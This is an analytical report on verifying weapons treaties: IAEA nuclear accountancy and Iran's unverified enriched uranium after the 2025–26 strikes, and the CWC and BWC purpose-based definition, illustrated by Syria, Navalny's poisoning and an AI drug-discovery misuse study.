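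BNFL's safeguards staff noticed that gap in March 2005, while several of the plant's safety detectors were out of order. To that extent accountancy worked, but slowly. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had access to the same accounts and a one-month detection goal, but they missed the leak too. In 2001 BNFL and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational", but after the leak BNFL said its accounting system had never been designed to track material in real time.

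An operator can also have more plutonium than it thinks. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained stuck in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers cleaning up the plant had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. An inspector would have had trouble noticing the loss of plutonium that the operator did not know it had.

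Nobody has shown that any of these cases was a diversion, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of restricting inspectors to hide one. Kuperman and colleagues still conclude that governments should not allow more plants of this kind until safeguards can meet their detection goals. Better instruments will not make that possible soon. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho in Japan, acknowledged in 2006 that an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would still leave that plant far from the goal. At a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, with an error of 0.7 per cent, the smallest loss that could be detected is about 184 kg, or 23 SQ.

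Whether that justifies a halt to construction depends on how much seals, cameras and resident inspectors can add. They help most in storage areas and at entrances, but a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves and tanks that inspectors cannot watch or seal all of them.

### Material that nobody declares

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret nuclear programme in Iraq. In 1997 the IAEA responded by introducing the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that it negotiates with each state. The protocol requires a state to declare much more about its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places to look for anything undeclared.

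States do not have to accept the protocol, and it does not guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden plant, a limit that Lyman reported the IAEA's own director of safeguards had conceded. If a state accepts the protocol and the IAEA concludes that it has no undeclared material or activities, the agency may reduce inspections at the state's declared plants, because a government that diverted material would need a secret plant to process it. By 2010 the IAEA was applying this approach, called integrated safeguards, in 47 states.

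Kuperman and colleagues object that the approach requires great confidence that inspectors would find every hidden plant and that a government could not send the material to a second country. They welcome the search for secret sites but do not want the IAEA to weaken its checks at declared sites in exchange. The objection is strongest for plutonium plants, where the checks are already weak. At an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA probably loses less by visiting less often.

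A centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, contains no uranium while it is in the workshop, so it does not appear in any material balance. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for some years, but never brought it into force. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The IAEA therefore did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, although it was still measuring the uranium that came out of the declared plants.

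### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it. The estimate for the other 8 kg is based on information from Iran and the plants' operating records. About 42 kg of such uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one SQ, so the verified stock is 10.3 SQ and the total estimated stock is 10.5 SQ.

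No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced uranium enriched to this level. That material made up less than 5 per cent by weight of the enriched uranium that Iran held as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants take in and produce. Two-thirds of the hexafluoride stock, or 6,024 kg, was enriched to no more than 5 per cent and amounts to only about four significant quantities (SQ).

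Until June 2025 the IAEA had what it calls continuity of knowledge over this material. Inspectors measure a container once, and afterwards seals, cameras and repeat visits let them assume the contents have not changed. If this monitoring is interrupted, they have to find the container and measure it again.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. That same day Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped all inspections and withdrew its staff.

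On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026), it replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. By the end of July, it was reminding Iran that the one-month goal for verifying high enriched uranium had already passed.

In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors then returned to the sites that had not been bombed, and by February 2026 they had visited all of them except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, seven of which had contained declared nuclear material. It cancelled the Cairo agreement in November 2025, on the day the IAEA's Board asked for detailed reports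 on the uranium stock.

The IAEA still had commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so on 6 February 2026 the agency asked to verify the stock in the tunnels. Iran replied that the complex had been the target of illegal attacks and that normal safeguards were untenable. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

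Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station for three days in June. They then had no access to any declared facility for the rest of the summer, according to a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The IAEA Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council for more than a year, according to the same four governments in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to three with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

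In its report of 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the bombing began, the IAEA was still unable to verify the stock. It wanted the situation corrected "with the utmost urgency", according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency also did not know where the fourth enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the last quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

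Iran blames the attacks. It told the IAEA in November that talks on inspections could not proceed under threat of further bombing, and it worried that information given to inspectors might leak, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. These are serious concerns. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and one of the governments now demanding access to the sites had bombed them.

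Iran's foreign ministry also blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance itself. The attacks cannot have caused it, because the Board made its finding the day before the first strike and based it on events since 2019. On access, the IAEA's legal position is that Iran's duties under the agreement do not depend on the removal of threats.

The IAEA knows the opening stock of Iran's 60 per cent uranium but not the closing stock, so it cannot calculate a MUF to compare with an alarm level. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels, and according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western powers think that most of the stock survived. These are informed guesses. If inspectors get in and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the bombing destroyed or buried the rest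 or somebody took it away.

### Weapon design that uses no nuclear material

A state that wants a bomb needs a design as well as fissile material. Much of the design work, such as computer modelling, uses no uranium or plutonium, so material accountancy does not detect it. National secrecy laws restrict knowledge of weapon design, but governments disagree about whether the IAEA may investigate such work.

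The case against inspecting weapons research that involves no nuclear material relies on the wording of safeguards agreements. Article III of the NPT applies safeguards to nuclear material, and the IAEA's template agreement gives them the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that such material is not diverted to nuclear explosives. On this reading, if a laboratory has no nuclear material, there is nothing to divert and inspectors have no authority to inspect it, however suspicious the research looks. Iran made this argument for years when the IAEA asked about documents that appeared to describe weapons research. It called them the "alleged studies" and dismissed them as forgeries.

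Supporters of a wider mandate cite another phrase in Article III, under which safeguards are meant to verify a state's "obligations assumed under this Treaty". Those obligations include Article II's ban on making nuclear weapons, so supporters argue that inspectors should be able to examine any work towards one. But the same sentence of Article III also refers to preventing the diversion of nuclear energy, which suggests a focus on material. Article II is also unclear about when research becomes manufacture.

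The IAEA has to check that a state has declared all its nuclear material. It can argue, more modestly, that evidence of design work is relevant to this check, because a government that is designing a bomb has an obvious reason to hide some material. On this view, the agency may ask about explosives tests or computer models because the answers may lead it to undeclared material.

The Board has tended to word its requests in the same way. In November 2024 it asked for a comprehensive report on the "possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" in Iran. *Taleghan 2*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, complains that Iran has never answered the IAEA's questions about the Taleghan sites, which the institute links to past weapons work.

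Even a small discrepancy can give inspectors a reason to ask what a site has been doing. In 2011 the IAEA found a discrepancy of 19.8 kg of natural uranium at a laboratory in Tehran, connected with experiments between 1995 and 2002. That is about one five-hundredth of an SQ and of no direct use in a weapon, but Iran had to explain the laboratory's work.

Newer agreements have not settled the dispute. The Additional Protocol covers research on producing and processing nuclear fuel, even where no nuclear material is present, but it does not require states to declare weapon design. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers banned specific design activities, including computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices. It did not specify how inspectors would check that ban, and Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate to do so.

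The modest argument seems the soundest of the three, since it relies on a duty that the IAEA clearly has. Its weakness is that a government could keep all its declared material in order while it perfected a design, and inspectors might never find a connection to undeclared material. The IAEA's detection goals partly allow for this, since they assume that a state already has everything it needs for a weapon except the nuclear material. Inspectors who watch the material closely therefore do not need to know how far the design has progressed. Once they lose sight of the material, as in Iran, that assumption no longer helps, and other governments urgently want to know about the design work.

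### Proving presence and proving absence

In August 2012 the IAEA reported that it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material, but could not give "credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material. Inspectors can support the first statement with measurements because the operator declares how many items a store holds, and the sampling formula depends on that number.

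For undeclared material there is no such list, and nobody knows which buildings to sample. Inspectors sometimes find it by searching. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says the investigation behind the Board's report began after inspectors detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. If years of searching turn up nothing, inspectors can reasonably be more confident that nothing is there, but how confident depends on how well they have searched and how open the state has been. Measuring the declared stock can't provide that confidence. In Iran the IAEA can no longer verify even the declared stock, and the 440.9 kg in its reports is an estimate of what existed on the day the bombing began.

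## The general-purpose criterion: prohibition by purpose

Poisons and germs have no scarce ingredient that inspectors could count as they count plutonium, so the BWC and the CWC define the weapons by how someone intends to use these substances.

### The wording of the two definitions

Article I of the BWC, reproduced in OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), and Article II of the CWC have the same basic parts.

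| Part of the rule | BWC, Article I | CWC, Article II |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Microbial and other biological agents, and toxins | Toxic chemicals and their precursors |
| Permitted purposes | Preventing disease, protection, other peaceful purposes | Peaceful purposes, protection, some military purposes, law enforcement |
| Type and quantity | Must have a justification for a permitted purpose | Must be consistent with a permitted purpose |
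| Hardware | Weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use | Munitions, devices and equipment specifically designed to harm people with toxic chemicals |

Both definitions start very broad. The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC covers any chemical that can do harm through its "chemical action on life processes". This wording excludes explosives and petrol when they injure people by blast or fire, but it includes bleach, insecticide and most medicines at a high enough dose.

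Without exceptions, the CWC would outlaw pharmacies and the BWC would outlaw vaccine factories. The BWC therefore exempts disease prevention, protective work such as testing masks and detectors, and other peaceful purposes. The CWC's longer list of "purposes not prohibited" covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, as well as protection against toxic chemicals. It also covers military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as firing a rocket with toxic fuel. Its last exception, which the BWC lacks, is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes", and it has caused a good deal of trouble.

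A chemical held for a permitted purpose must also be of a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A government could not justify keeping nerve gas by claiming it was for killing rats, because pest controllers do not use nerve gas. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify keeping a small sample of the gas, but not a warehouse full of it.

The BWC achieves nearly the same effect in fewer words. Its clause on agents and toxins bans types and quantities that have "no justification" for a peaceful purpose. The clause does not mention intention, so a laboratory needs a good peaceful reason for the agents and toxins it keeps, whatever its director intends. Hostile purposes are mentioned only in the clause on weapons and delivery equipment.

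The CWC counts chemicals, munitions and delivery equipment as weapons "together or separately", so an empty shell designed to spread poison is also a chemical weapon. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have met the definition. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Syrian officials told the inspectors that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

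### Quantity as evidence of intent

A city waterworks may lawfully keep many tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a single cylinder of chlorine on a military helicopter is a chemical weapon if the crew intends to drop it on a village. No fixed limit on quantity could deal with both cases, because a limit low enough to ban the cylinder would also ban the waterworks' supply.

Under the general-purpose criterion, quantity is therefore evidence about intent. An inspector who finds ten times as much of a chemical as a factory could use in a year has reason to suspect that the declared purpose is false or incomplete, and the owner has to explain the surplus. But a small stock does not show that the purpose is peaceful, since a tiny amount of some poisons is enough to murder someone.

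The case against a minimum amount is clearest in criminal law. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group that Perry Robinson ran with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, drafted a treaty that would make it an international crime for any individual to make or use these weapons. The draft sets no minimum amount. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately kept production below it. Prosecutors would instead decide whether a small offence was trivial or the start of something worse.

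Article II of the CWC contains fixed numbers in its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The definition includes plants built or used since 1946 to make any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year, but it leaves out plants with a capacity of less than one tonne. These numbers determine which buildings a state has to close and destroy, but a smaller amount of poison is still unlawful if somebody made it for war.

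An IAEA inspector also treats a quantity as a reason to ask questions, but the significant quantity is the same in every country. The appropriate amount of a chemical depends on the holder's business, so an inspector has to understand that business before judging the amount.

### From the Washington conference to the BWC

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts considered how to restrict poison gas and decided that it was impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because industry was using several war gases in growing amounts. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, from The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, reports that some delegates wanted to limit the quantities that factories could make, but most thought even this was impractical. The experts saw only one workable rule, a ban on gassing cities, which would have left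 armies free to gas each other. The American delegation overruled its own experts, and the conference agreed to ban the use of gas in war altogether. That treaty failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 also banned use.

A ban on using gas left governments free to make and store it. By the late 1920s, diplomats had realised they would also have to forbid peacetime preparations, which meant finding a way to distinguish a weapons factory from a dye works. A special commission in Geneva offered a solution in May 1932. Slides from The Trench (2018) identify the commission's report as the foundation of the general-purpose criterion. The complete idea first appeared in the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, which ended without an agreement.

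The criterion therefore predates the 1954 protocols to the Brussels Treaty, where some accounts of it begin. In those protocols, West Germany promised its new allies in the Western European Union that it would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) left the definitions to an annex, whose drafters had to define chemical weapons without shutting down the German chemical industry. They began with equipment designed to use the toxic properties of chemicals for military purposes, added the chemicals themselves, and then excluded quantities that did not exceed peaceful civilian needs. This definition is recognisably the modern test, though it started with equipment.

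Britain brought the approach into the negotiations on biological weapons. Frederick Mulley, the British disarmament minister, presented a working paper on microbiological warfare in Geneva on 6 August 1968 (date from CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). The paper pointed out that most of the microbes an army might use also have peaceful uses. It suggested banning their production either on a scale that had no independent peaceful justification or for hostile purposes. The British draft convention of July 1969 turned the first suggestion into a rule about "types" and "quantities". It also banned research aimed at producing such agents.

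The United States and the Soviet Union rewrote the British text in private talks between April and August 1971. *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001) reports that the Nixon administration wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly so that it could concentrate on nuclear arms talks. The two governments cut the explicit ban on use, all mention of research, and the UN Secretary-General's role in investigating complaints. When they presented identical drafts on 5 August, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one, though later changes won over Britain and three others.

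The wording on types and quantities survived. Dropping the ban on use probably did little legal harm, since a state that may not acquire or keep a weapon can hardly use it lawfully. Members also confirmed the ban in a declaration in 1996. The omission of research is more serious, because a government can do much of the early work on a weapon before it has any stock to justify.

### Perry Robinson's case for a purpose rule

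Perry Robinson gave two reasons for the criterion, that many chemicals are dual-use and that lists go out of date. From these he concluded that the CWC is "not in fact a prohibition of chemical weapons at all" but a prohibition of certain purposes.

The experts in Washington had encountered the first reason in 1922. It doesn't show by itself that a purpose rule is necessary, since uranium has peaceful uses too and the IAEA controls it by counting. Counting works for uranium because there are few materials to track and few places that handle them. To count chemicals, inspectors would have to watch much of the world's industry.

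The second reason looks stronger now than it did when Perry Robinson wrote in 2000. CWC members added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's lists only after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, but the agents were already chemical weapons because of the purpose they were made for. An assassin therefore gains no legal advantage by choosing an unlisted poison.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine, the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale in the First World War, is on none of the CWC's lists. Syria joined the treaty in 2013. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people they could name. The Syrian government of the time denied using chemical weapons.

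The OPCW's Director-General reported a similar finding in 2026 about a 1 October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder, which hit a cave system and injured 35 people. An earlier OPCW mission had identified an industrial chlorine cylinder at the site.

The definition is easy to apply here, because dropping a chlorine cylinder from a helicopter has no peaceful purpose. Establishing the facts was much harder, and the report on Kafr Zeita came out more than nine years after the attack. Investigators first needed access to Syrian territory and documents, which they got only after a change of government. A treaty that only listed banned chemicals would either have left out chlorine or disrupted water treatment worldwide, and investigators would still have had to find out who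 flew the helicopter.

### Tear gas in war

The CWC bans the use of all riot-control agents, including tear gas, as a method of warfare. It defines these agents as chemicals not on its lists that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends.

Governments and lawyers have disagreed about whether tear gas falls under the general definition of a toxic chemical. If it does not, an army could fill artillery shells with tear gas in peacetime and break the treaty only by firing them. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue that every riot-control agent is a toxic chemical and therefore subject to the general-purpose criterion. On that view, tear gas that an army stores for the battlefield is a chemical weapon before anyone fires it. The treaty's text supports them, because it defines toxic chemicals to include any that cause "temporary incapacitation".

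Even so, the line between policing and warfare is not always clear. The United States has long held that its forces may use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. Using it in a front-line trench is much more clearly warfare. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times at its request, and their reports confirm that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a common tear gas. Each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons, and the number of allegations is growing. Finding CS on the battlefield is good evidence of its purpose, but it doesn't prove who brought it there.

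### Drugs as incapacitating weapons

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl to knock everyone out, then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas and the lack of prompt medical care.

Russia could say that it was enforcing the law, which is a permitted purpose. The CWC does not explicitly limit police to tear gas. Several governments worried that states could develop powerful sedatives for the police and then have a new weapon ready for war. They proposed a formal understanding that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not legitimate law enforcement.

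Russia opposed the proposal. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2021) complained that the sponsors could not say which chemicals they meant, or even roughly how many. Shulgin said that the CWC clearly named weapons such as sarin, soman, lewisite and mustard, and that drugs of this kind fell into none of its categories. Shulgin also warned that the proposal would cover anaesthetics that hospitals give as an aerosol, complicate trade in medicines and impose new duties that required a formal amendment.

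The CWC's definition covers any chemical that can temporarily incapacitate people, including those its drafters had never heard of, so the first part of this argument is wrong to treat the convention as a list. The hospital example also fails, because treating a patient is a medical purpose and the proposal concerned only law enforcement.

Shulgin's point about amendment is better. "Law enforcement" is a broad phrase, and a member that relied on its ordinary meaning could fairly complain if other members narrowed it by a vote. But the type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the purpose. Police who spray a sedative into a crowded hall cannot control how much each person breathes in, and some will get a fatal dose. Such a drug does not seem to fit the purpose of freeing hostages alive, and the deaths in Moscow are strong evidence for this. In December 2021, CWC members adopted the understanding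 over Russia's objections.

The 2001 OPCW article also warned against proposals to make using biological weapons a crime only if the user had "lethal intent". That would have exempted agents that make people ill without killing them. The article argued that the chemical and biological weapons treaties both depend on hostile intent, and that an army that wants to disable its enemies certainly has hostile intent.

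### Epibatidine and the death of Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) concludes that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity. The five governments accused Russia of breaking the CWC and the BWC.

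Epibatidine is a good test of the criterion because it is on none of the CWC's lists and chemists have been making it since the 1990s in the hope of developing a new painkiller. According to the OPCW's Director-General, they gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a fatal one was too small. It is more toxic than VX, one of the nerve agents on the CWC's strictest list. A laboratory that made a little for pain research would be within the law.

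Russia denied the allegation, and its representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, also said that toxins like epibatidine "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW" because they fall under the BWC, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026). The choice of treaty matters in practice because the BWC has no inspectorate.

The Director-General rejected Russia's position in a letter of 2 March 2026. Article II of the CWC covers toxic chemicals whether they come from a frog or a laboratory, and the UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* thanked the Director-General for confirming this. The treaty's lists have included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the start, so Russia's position is very hard to reconcile with the text. The BWC can apply as well.

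At the same session in March, governments cited circumstances as evidence of purpose. The Czech Republic (2026) told the council that epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia and that there was no "plausible benign explanation" for its presence. *Statement of the European Union*, by Cyprus's ambassador, Attas (2026), backed the five governments' findings, and eleven other countries aligned themselves with it.

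This is how the criterion should work for a substance that nobody thought to list. If the toxin was in the samples, it is hard to think of a medical or industrial reason for it to be in a prisoner's body. The laboratory finding is the weaker part of the case, because it comes from five governments that were already at odds with Russia. The Director-General described the toxin only as "reportedly identified", and other states have to decide how far they trust those laboratories.

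The five governments put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, the CWC's procedure for clarifying doubts. Russia replied on 13 March, the last day of the session, and OPCW's *Note by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2026) circulated the reply to council members.

### Toxic molecules from an AI model

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to search for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on science and weapons treaties had asked the company how somebody might misuse its work. The company's software normally avoided toxic molecules, and the researchers made it search for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included VX and other known nerve agents, which had not been in the training data, and many new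 molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

The researchers made none of these chemicals. The scores were predictions, and some of the molecules may be harmless or impossible to make. But the experiment illustrates Perry Robinson's second reason. No committee could assess 40,000 candidates for a list, and another run would have produced more. Under the criterion, anyone who made one of them to hurt people would have a chemical weapon, even if no government had heard of the chemical.

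The criterion covers the file of molecules less neatly, because a description of a poison is not a toxic chemical and so cannot be a chemical weapon under Article II. A government that commissioned such a file for a weapons programme might still be breaking the ban on developing chemical weapons, and the file could be evidence of that. Researchers who produced the same file to warn the public would not be breaking the ban.

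The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI in December 2024. By March 2026 the group had written a report, which was awaiting formal adoption. The report covers subjects including automated laboratories and the prediction of molecular properties.

### Whether anyone can prove intent

Nobody can observe a purpose, so the treaties solve part of the problem by also judging the owner's outward conduct. Types, quantities and specially designed hardware are all visible, and if they are badly mismatched with a peaceful purpose, the owner is in violation even if they insist that the plan was peaceful. The Harvard Sussex Program's commentary cites two CWC experts, Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, who, to distinguish weapons development from permitted research, would also look at the equipment and methods used.

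Courts often infer intention and knowledge from such facts, sometimes in cases about ordinary industrial chemicals. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes after prosecutors proved that he had supplied chemicals to Iraq in the 1980s knowing that it would use them to make chemical weapons.

But van Anraat's trial took place long after the attacks. An inspector wants to discover a weapons programme before anyone uses the weapons, when the evidence is thinner. The objection is most convincing for early research. Both treaties ban development but not research, and in 1985 Sims wrote that drawing a line through "research and development" required a "suspension of disbelief". A scientist who studies how a dangerous microbe infects people may do the same experiments for a vaccine institute as for an army. The work usually becomes distinctive when someone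 tries to produce a large stock of the microbe or find ways to spread it.

The criterion therefore works tolerably well against stockpiles but badly against small laboratories. This weakness is a worse problem for the BWC, because the organisms it covers can multiply and it has no inspectors.

### Whether the definition is too broad

The second objection is that a definition covering almost every chemical will turn ordinary crimes into violations of an arms treaty. The US Supreme Court faced such a case in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

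Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. Over several months she put irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob at least 24 times. The friend usually noticed the chemicals and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the CWC, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

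Bond was guilty on a literal reading of the law, which copied the treaty's definition. Her chemicals were toxic, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. All nine justices nevertheless rejected the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said that on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He said the law's core concerns were war, assassination and terrorism, and refused to turn it into "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". The other three thought that the law plainly covered Bond, but that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her.

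The decision weakens the criterion less than it may seem to, because Roberts relied on the division of power between the federal government and the states, under which local assaults are normally a matter for state courts, and expressly declined to interpret the CWC itself. Most countries don't have this problem of divided power. A country can also meet its treaty duties by punishing a minor poisoning under its ordinary criminal law.

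Still, the critics have a point about the treaty's breadth. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General described any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity as a chemical weapon, which on its face includes what Bond did. The breadth is tolerable only because prosecutors and governments use their judgement, and they sometimes get it wrong, as Bond's prosecutors did. But if the CWC exempted attacks on one person, it would also exempt the poisoning of a dissident in prison.

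### Who enforces the criterion

National governments do most of the daily work. Article VI of the CWC requires each state to ensure that people on its territory make, keep and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Article VII requires it to pass criminal laws that also apply to its citizens abroad. In practice, police and customs officers are among those who have to notice when somebody acquires an unlisted poison for a prohibited purpose.

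Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) is a typical example. It repeats the criterion almost word for word, including the condition on types and quantities, and sets up an authority to administer it. It is slightly stricter than the treaty because it leaves out the exception for military purposes and limits the exception for law enforcement to Botswana's territory.

National laws are uneven, however. The BWC requires members to prohibit biological weapons at home but does not explicitly require criminal penalties. The Harvard Sussex Program found that in New Zealand the maximum sentence was ten years for a biological weapons offence and life for a similar chemical one. Neither the BWC nor the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to prosecute a foreigner who used such weapons abroad and then entered its territory. The program drafted a treaty to close that gap, and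 the Netherlands presented it to an EU working group in 2002, but governments have not adopted it.

Perry Robinson worried that governments would neglect the criterion because the danger seemed remote. Even the British authority, which he considered the best, did not explicitly mention the criterion in its annual report for 1998. He also complained that the OPCW's confidentiality rules prevented outsiders from judging how well the inspection system worked.

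A more basic weakness of national enforcement is that it depends on the state being honest. It can deal with a poisoner or a terrorist group, but in the Navalny case the authority responsible for enforcing the CWC belonged to the government accused of breaking it. Other governments then have to act, and the OPCW can do little without them. Its Director-General told members in March 2026 that the secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. In 2018, members gave the secretariat the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but they would need to make a separate decision to extend that job to any other country. Russia maintains that the OPCW has no right to identify culprits at all, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

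The OPCW can confirm which poison somebody used, as it did after the Novichok attacks on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and on Navalny in 2020. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* notes that the OPCW did not formally declare Russia in violation either time. If its members made such a finding, they could suspend some of Russia's rights under the treaty or refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

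## The chemical schedules: lists and thresholds for inspection

The CWC's three Schedules determine which chemicals a government has to report to the OPCW and which plants inspectors may visit. Inspectors need these lists because the treaty's ban covers almost every poison, which gives them no starting point. Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials, point out in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the lists do not define a chemical weapon, but some people read them that way. When members added chemicals to the strictest list in 2019, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons treaties, titled its report *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

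That headline is less wrong about Schedule 1 than it would be about the other two lists, because Schedule 1 has some prohibitions of its own. A member state may transfer these chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not transfer them again.

### How a chemical gets onto a list

The *Annex on Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the treaty's criteria, which take into account both a chemical's danger and its commercial use. The examples come from Rautenbach and Kumar.

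| List | Main criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Has a history as a weapon or poses a high risk; little or no permitted use | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| Schedule 2 | Poses a significant risk, as a poison or as a precursor; industry does not make it in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles |
| Schedule 3 | Has a history as a weapon or poses some risk; industry may make it in large quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics |

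Members only have to consider these criteria, so the lists result from bargaining and do not rank chemicals by danger. Phosgene was one of the first military poison gases, yet it is on the least restrictive list because plastics makers need so much of it.

Most of the entries are precursors, the ingredients used to make poisons. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, counted 43 chemicals and families of chemicals on the original lists, of which 27 were precursors and 16 were themselves poisons.

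### The ceiling and the thresholds

No country may hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. A state that exceeds this limit is in breach whatever its reasons, and the treaty contains no other quantity limit of this kind. A state within the limit must still satisfy the general-purpose criterion.

Few organisations handle these chemicals legally. Britain licensed 11 in 2025, including two that could produce them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). One consignment entered the country that year. The sending and receiving governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before such a transfer.

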